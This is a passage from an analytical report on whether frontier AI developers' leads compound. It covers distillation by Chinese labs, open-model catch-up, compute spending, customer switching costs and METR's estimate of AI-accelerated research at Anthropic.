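Researchers move both to and from the leading developers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while many have left universities for the largest developers. Leaders can usually pay more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that of junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably helps leaders at least as much as followers.

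The effect may be different between companies that can match each other's salaries. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals before its recovery in 2026, which suggests that a rich follower can buy some of what it lacks. But Meta also had plenty of money for compute, so it's hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

### What distillation passes on

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects difficult questions, has the teacher answer them, removes the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained an Alibaba model on the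 resulting 10,750 examples.

The original technique is more powerful. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the student learns to match all these probabilities. Customers of a commercial model see only the text it produces, so a rival gets much less information from each answer.

DeepSeek measured how much a model can learn from text alone. It trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a teacher model. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

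| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| No teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

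The 32-billion-parameter student did far better than the model of the same size that had learned by itself, so for a small model a good teacher was worth more than a great deal of trial and error. Smaller students kept most of R1's skill on the MATH problems but lost much of it on harder competition mathematics, science and programming. (R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so the largest student isn't much smaller in that respect.)

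How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI calculates that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for the same GPQA score several-fold, and for the same MATH score by several orders of magnitude. Savings across a broad range of tasks are smaller. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the reasons. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

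Distillation can't replace the later stages of training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and another company's model can't do it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, adds that the hard part is building varied tasks and graders that a model can't cheat. Another model's answers give a follower a good start, but it has to build the tasks and graders and run the reinforcement learning itself.

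Distillation favours followers more than any other channel does by Epoch AI's test, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Leaders do distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and borrowing between countries goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Thinking Machines was also trying to catch up, so this was one follower learning from another.

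### How much distillation explains

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the developer redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

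Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so the two companies collected enough to improve their models noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said it led to significantly shorter development times and lower costs. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers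 told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but some of what they did publish is inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after the original R1, though later versions of V3 could have used them.

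They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi-K3 in July. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that this left too little time for Fable 5 to have much effect. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start collecting data within a day, but not that it can finish training on it within weeks.

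Lambert also thinks that distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. A smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one. The Zyphra researcher expects that cutting off access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much, since they could pay Chinese experts to write training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

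Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Zyphra distils other companies' models itself. Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies considerably with particular skills, such as using software tools. But the delay has barely changed since 2024, which makes it harder to argue that distillation is the main reason they narrowed the gap. Distillation may have done more to stop the gap from widening.

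### Whether followers are catching up faster

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that open models catch up in each generation in half the time they took in the one before. The study divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), uses a separate set of benchmarks for each, and measures how long open models took to match an early closed model of that era.

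In the first era, followers took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in six months.

Three eras are very few for inferring a trend, and the result depends on which model the delay is measured from. At the end of the first era, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on the study's 100-point scale, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Measuring the first era's delay from its last leading model instead of an early one would make it shorter than the second era's.

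The benchmarks are also public, so developers can train for them. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge this, and they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 beats it on their combined score. *How far behind are open models* found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the moving frontier by a roughly constant three to four months. For each day, it compared the best open model with the most recent frontier model it might plausibly equal. This standard is generous, because the open model needs to win in only 5% of recalculations with resampled test results. If it had to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months.

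Later measurements are similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity.

Both findings could be true if followers are getting quicker at reproducing the first model with a new kind of ability while leaders release its successors more often. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. To erase a lead, a follower has to gain on the latest model, and the lag behind the latest model has been roughly constant.

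Even where followers do gain, copying may not be the cause. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the skills where they are furthest behind. But after accounting for how good a developer's previous model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival leads to a larger improvement. Weak skills may be easier to improve than strong ones, though the study can't identify the cause.

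### What leaders can do to slow followers

The obvious way to defend a lead is to publish less. A developer that does so loses outside criticism and possibly some researchers who want public credit for their work, and it probably delays followers by only months. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, and an academic team reproduced most of AlphaFold 2's performance before the full paper appeared.

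Restricting access works better against distillation, because a follower needs the model's answers to train on. A leader can delay a release or sell its best model only to selected customers. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. But every month of delay costs revenue, and customers may go to a rival. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling other companies direct access to its models to build on.

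Partial restrictions are less burdensome, but developers can evade them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Distillers often posed as students, security researchers and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on applicants from these groups, including honest ones.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training other models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small model trained only on questions and final answers scored 3.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. When trained on full worked solutions from commercial models, it scored 52 to 55%. The gain was smaller on harder problems, where worked solutions raised its score from about 11% to between 12 and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning were less useful than the full text but still helped,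 so a company that shows customers a summary still reveals material that others can use for training.

Google soon stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, even though early research had relied on it, probably to keep competitors from training on it. Hiding the reasoning takes away one way for customers to check how a model reached its answer, and it doesn't fully prevent copying. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

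Companies can also look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of similar questions from connected accounts, and share what they find. The American agencies advise giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. A paying customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without warning. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't affect legitimate customers.

None of this stops an employee from leaving with ideas. A company can let fewer people see its most valuable research, but its researchers would then learn less from one another, and its progress would probably slow.

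### Catching up is not overtaking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to start from. The other channels have a similar limit, because a follower that has learned everything the leader knows has nothing left to copy.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts this into a formula. It imagines that the leader stops completely while the follower continues. Part of the follower's progress comes from its own research at a steady rate, and part from the leader, in proportion to the remaining gap. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead in time, is

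(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is how much the follower was getting from the leader for each unit of its own research. With no copying, u is close to zero and a six-month lead takes six months to close. The more the follower depended on copying, the longer it takes, because its main source of progress dries up as it gets closer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch up, and the paper uses that figure. For a six-month lead, this gives a u of about 3.9, which means that copying would supply about 80% of the follower's progress. By the time the follower drew level, it would be advancing at a fifth of its earlier speed. The 80% is no more certain than the 12-month forecast used to calculate it. It also depends on the length of the lead, since the same calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead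 and 58% for an eight-month one.

Copying can still help a follower to overtake. It saves compute that the follower can spend on its own research, and a company that is three months behind needs a smaller breakthrough than one that is a year behind. A model trained on another model's outputs can even surpass that model if its developer adds enough good data and further training. Lambert believes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet surpassed a larger Claude model this way. But the additional progress has to come from the follower's own work, so a follower that relies mainly on copying can stay a few months behind for years without taking the lead.

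## What made leads last, and whether frontier AI has it

Samsung stayed ahead in memory chips for more than 30 years, and Google has led web search for about 20, although rivals could copy much of what both companies did. The histories of chips and search suggest five conditions that can make a lead last despite copying:

1. The leader has know-how that rivals cannot copy and that still helps after the technology changes. TSMC has stayed ahead through several generations of its manufacturing process, whereas experience with one memory chip was usually little help with the next.
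2. Competing costs so much that few companies can stay in. New chip factories cost about $20 billion, and three companies now make more than 90% of DRAM, which 32 companies once sold.
3. The product improves as people use it, so the company with the most users improves fastest. The search engine Cliqz had too few users to answer rare queries well.
4. Customers find it hard to switch, or don't want to, even when a rival's product is as good. AMD's market share never rose above 22% while it had faster processors than Intel.
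5. The leader controls something that rivals need and can't get enough of elsewhere. Google pays to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, each of which has only one default.

A condition can protect a group of companies without protecting the one in front. The price of a factory keeps newcomers out of chipmaking, but it didn't stop TSMC from overtaking Intel, because TSMC could pay for factories too. A condition protects the leader only if the leader has more of it than its closest rivals. In the gap model, only that difference can strengthen feedback or weaken catch-up between the leading companies.

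### What it costs to stay at the frontier

A frontier developer spends more on compute than on anything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates are in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, with other chips converted by how many calculations they can do per second. The last column shows how far below the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index each developer was about six months later.

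| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100s) | 90% range | Points behind, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 0.3 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.7 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 7.0 |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially rough, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other purposes, so DeepMind can't train models on it.

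The amount of compute a developer needs rises very quickly. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and its compute grew 17-fold over the next two years. A rival that had matched it in 2023 and added nothing would have had 6% as much by the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the latter rate, six months of spending would equal the price of a chip factory.

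Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes on research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Developing a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more revenue can more easily afford it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Their sales could hardly pay for research on this scale.

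Investors have made cost less of a barrier than it looks. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and had $131 billion on hand. A newcomer could still reach the frontier as recently as 2025, when xAI did.

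Anthropic has promised to pay far more in future. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, citing a filing of 2 November. A filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, so its sales have to keep growing just to cover that bill.

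Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it needs the capacity, while many of its customers can use less or leave with little notice. Kahn reports that as of June, customers had firmly committed about $10.8 billion to Anthropic, little more than 1% of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. The company is trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Until it does, a long period with a worse model than its competitors' would be dangerous. The high costs that keep newcomers out could also force a leader out of the market after a few bad releases.

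### Who controls the chips

Developers want more compute than they can get. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and still not meet demand. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

Neither of the two leading developers controls the supply of AI compute. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips provide most of it, and Nvidia sells them to many competing companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, much as AMD got better manufacturing than Intel's by buying it from TSMC. Because anyone can buy these inputs, they help followers more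 than they protect a leader.

Google comes closest to controlling the input. At the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than any other company, according to Epoch AI, which tracks the holdings of the four largest owners. This is mainly because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than the central estimate of all the compute OpenAI had nine months earlier.

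Google could keep more of these chips for Gemini, but it rents many of them to Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first. It uses four kinds of chips and is arranging to lease data centres of its own so that it depends on them less. If Google did cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment, so the threat is probably weaker than one would expect from Google's share of the chips.

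Between May and October 2026, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The owner of a follower thus chose to rent capacity to one of the leaders.

Long contracts could still give a few companies control over new capacity. If they reserve most of it for years ahead, smaller developers may not find enough at any price. That would protect the leading companies from newcomers, but not from one another.

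### Compute without a lead

Meta and xAI both had a great deal of compute, but neither gained a lasting lead. Meta's best model was far behind the frontier at the end of 2025. xAI used a lot of compute on Grok 4, but the model held second place for only four months.

Anthropic rose with less compute than its main rival, OpenAI. It had about two thirds as much at the end of 2025, and six months later their models were level. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) reports that OpenAI was using the difference as a selling point with investors. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some other developers.

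But Anthropic was only short of compute by OpenAI's standards. It had nearly twice as much as xAI and probably more than Meta's laboratory. Grok 4 makes xAI look richer than it was, because xAI put an unusually large share of a small total into one model. In the table, the order by compute matches the order by score except that Anthropic is ahead of Google, and the estimates for those two overlap. (Google, Meta and xAI were within a point of each other, so their order means little.)

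A compute advantage of about 50% evidently doesn't decide which company leads, but a tenfold advantage probably does, since Epoch AI doubts that better methods and copying together can make up for a gap that large. A developer therefore needs enough compute to be in the leading group, but something else must determine who is first within it.

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early in the year, ranks Anthropic last of the five labs on both compute and data, yet predicts that it will finish the year in the lead because of its staff and its use of AI in research. Epoch AI's later figures contradict the compute ranking, but the forecast has been fairly accurate, with Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied for first in late November.

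### How much know-how survived the move to reasoning models

Staff matter for their know-how, which protects a lead only if it stays useful when methods change. The move to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, tested whether it does.

Much of the old know-how should have stayed useful. Developers train a reasoning model from an ordinary language model, so a company that was good at pre-training had a better model to start from. It could also keep using its data and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together.

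The rankings nevertheless changed a great deal. Within a year, Meta and Mistral had fallen from close behind the top model to far behind it, xAI had almost caught up with it, and OpenAI had lost most of its early lead over Anthropic.

This resembles the arrival of a new generation of memory chips. But OpenAI was at or near the front before and after the change, so it must have kept some advantage. That advantage might have been know-how, or enough compute to try many ideas. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute). If new methods come mainly from running more experiments, then part of what looks like know-how is really compute, which rivals can buy.

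We can't measure how much of a company's recipe survived, because the recipes are secret. Meta and Mistral may have fallen back for reasons unrelated to reasoning models, and we have only one change of method to learn from.

Knowing how to divide work among different chips ought to remain useful after almost any change in training. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to the most suitable of its four kinds of chips. Rivals can't buy this software, just as Walmart's and Amazon's rivals couldn't buy the internal systems that helped those companies. The software lets Anthropic do more with the same compute, but it doesn't in itself produce a better model. Anthropic also described it in a document meant to attract investors.

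### What user data are worth

A search engine learns from clicks which result answered a question. An AI developer could learn similarly from conversations, by noting which answers people accept and where the model fails. There is little public evidence on how much this helps, and most of it comes from comparing companies.

FutureSearch ranks Google first for data because it has Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, followed by Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Yet it ranks Anthropic's models first, and concludes that data matter less than people think. Anthropic also has few ordinary users to learn from. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI with about a seventh as many users in the United States.

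Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Competition in Generative AI* that user data may matter more than this. They note that AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, which would make consumer subscriptions especially valuable for improving models. If so, Anthropic should be at a serious disadvantage, because most of its revenue comes from businesses, but its results don't show one. It might have progressed even faster with more consumers. It's also possible that a developer learns more from one programmer who runs and corrects a model's code than from hundreds of people chatting.

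Reinforcement learning probably makes users less necessary, because a developer can have its model attempt millions of tasks without any customers. The best test would be to train the same model with and without its users' data, as Cliqz did with its search engine. Without such an experiment, we can say only that having many more users hasn't given OpenAI or Google a lasting lead over Anthropic.

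### How easily customers leave

Egan and colleagues studied American card payments up to April 2026 and found that between 20% and 45% of subscribers to an AI service, depending on the provider, were still paying after a year. Many other kinds of subscription keep more of their customers. Switching rose when a company released a major model. The researchers also estimate that people care much more about having some AI service than about which one, and that they increasingly see the services as substitutes. The data exclude businesses and free users.

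Loyalty may be growing from this low level. Payment data from PNC Bank show subscriptions "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. But PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of AI users worldwide fell from more than half early in the year to 46.4% in May.

Businesses often buy from several developers at once. *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a survey by the technology company F5, in which organisations used seven AI models on average and 52% combined several. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios) reports that business leaders said their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch suppliers.

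Model use can shift within weeks. Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026) summarises data from Databricks, whose customers reach many developers' models through a single gateway. Between late September and early November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of the tokens these customers used on proprietary models. Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, fell from 5.5% to 0.6%, although it had the best score on Databricks' coding test. It cost $7.47 a task, compared with $1.62 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched Opus on the test for five cents a task, yet Opus had the largest share, so customers weren't choosing by price and test scores alone. The gateway makes switching easy, so these customers probably switch more than most.

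Replacing a model inside a finished product is much harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47% of their companies had changed the model in a working system. Of those companies, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, while 13% needed almost none. The new model did worse at 45% of them, and they had to rework the system or go back to the old model.

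Much of this work ties a customer to a particular model, not to the company that made it. PayPal trained a model further on its own examples, then found that it would have to repeat the training for every new model. It has since decided to do less of this training. Such a customer faces extra work even when it moves to the same developer's next model, which may be why many of OpenAI's customers stay on old versions. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro, while 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its most advanced models. The firm concluded that switching costs were rising.

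Software built around the models may tie customers more strongly to a developer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that customers have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so deeply into their work that a better rival model wouldn't make them switch. It estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears in six to 12 months, while switching costs last. Platforms for running AI agents could have the same effect. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) found that only 38% of those that installed Anthropic's platform did the same. But the survey covered 169 companies, and earlier rounds had put Anthropic's platform first in June and Microsoft's in July, partly because different people answered each time.

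Customers' spending has moved back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In August, 43.8% of American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's models overtook Anthropic's in spending at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Large companies often buy through other channels, so neither source covers the whole market.

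Sacra, a market-research company, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This shows how fast their use of AI has grown, but not that they would stay if Anthropic fell behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'.

### Which conditions protect the leader

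Because customers can switch easily, a developer with the best model gains them quickly. Their money pays for more compute, which helps the developer stay ahead. But those customers can also move to a rival that releases a better model, so the advantage has little time to build up. If switching were hard, a developer that lost its technical lead could keep its revenue and use it to catch up.

| Condition | Industrial case | State in frontier AI | Strength of evidence |
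|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how that rivals can't copy and that carries over | TSMC, through several generations of chips | Partly met. It could protect the leader, but OpenAI soon lost most of its early lead in reasoning models | Weak: one change of method and no direct measurement |
| Costs that few can afford | Memory chips, now made mainly by three companies | Met. It protects the leading group, whose members can all raise money | Strong for the costs, moderate for their effect on newcomers |
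| Users who improve the product | Google's advantage over Cliqz on rare queries | Unproven. Anthropic drew level with OpenAI with far fewer users | Weak: comparisons between companies, no experiments |
| Customers who find it hard to switch | Intel's customers when AMD had faster processors | Mostly unmet for subscribers, partly met inside finished products. It protects revenue more than capability | Moderate: good payment data for consumers, conflicting surveys of businesses |
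| Control of a scarce input | Google's default placement in search | Compute is scarce, but its owners rent it to competing developers. It protects the leading group and could protect Google | Fairly strong for 2026, but owners could change their policy |

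## Whether AI that does AI research would make leads compound

A better AI model can help to build its successor, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. A better disk drive, by contrast, was little use for designing the next one. The case for a compounding lead now rests largely on this loop, because none of the conditions that protected leaders in chips and search clearly protects one frontier AI developer from the others.

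The leader's staff can use a new model to help develop its successor weeks or months before anyone else has access. Rivals can usually pay to use the model once it goes on sale, but by then the leader's staff may already be using the next one.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers its use of coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves for long periods. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

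Running time doesn't measure what agents accomplish. In November a sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the rise could come from researchers learning which tasks suit an agent and changing what they hand over.

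Agents' success also varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that serves a model to users. High-level planning made up very little of what they wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice. METR (2026) had earlier dismissed an Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

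### How much faster models are improving

Activity can rise much faster than progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still means coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A company's progress might rise by less, because its researchers also have to wait for compute.

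METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic's models have improved. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured capability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which let them include unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

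The result depends on how METR did the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

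Including the recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain. METR guesses about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But the earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI dated to 2024, happened when AI contributed little to its own development.

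Outsiders can't check the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's private estimate was similar to METR's, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below a twofold speedup.

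### What the speed-up implies for feedback

METR's figures allow a better estimate of f, the extra speed a developer gets for each point it is ahead. Suppose Anthropic used to gain ten points a year and now gains 19. AI accounts for 80% of the extra nine points, or 7.2. A follower one year behind would be 19 points lower, and if its older models gave its researchers no help, it would progress 7.2 points a year more slowly for that reason. Dividing 7.2 by 19 gives an f of 0.38. (The starting pace of ten points is invented, but any other pace gives the same answer.)

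The estimate is higher if AI's help arrived suddenly. If all of it came in the last six months, a follower only 9.5 points behind would miss out on the same 7.2 points a year, and f would be 0.76. Some evidence suggests that the help came late. METR (2026) reported in February that AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones speed them up. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

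| METR's estimate | Speed-up | f if AI's help grew over a year | f if it came within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

These figures are all probably too high for a follower that can rent the leader's older models. Whether a lead compounds depends on how f compares with catch-up, c, but METR studied only one company. OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate during 2026, so Anthropic's closest rival was also speeding up.

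Anthropic was also behind when its acceleration began. It trailed OpenAI by about five points at the end of 2025 and was level with it by November 2026. If using AI to do AI research already strongly favoured the leader, OpenAI should have pulled away during that year. Some of Anthropic's extra speed may have come from catching up, since a company that is behind has more to learn from others.

Nobody has measured c directly, but the Chinese developers' progress is indirect evidence about it. They have far less compute than the American leaders, which should make them slower, yet the best of them stayed eight to ten points behind from the end of 2023 to the middle of 2026. In the gap model, a gap can stay constant despite the leader's rate advantage only if c is larger than f. If extra compute added four points a year to the Americans' progress (another invented figure) and the gap was eight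 points, c exceeded f by 0.5.

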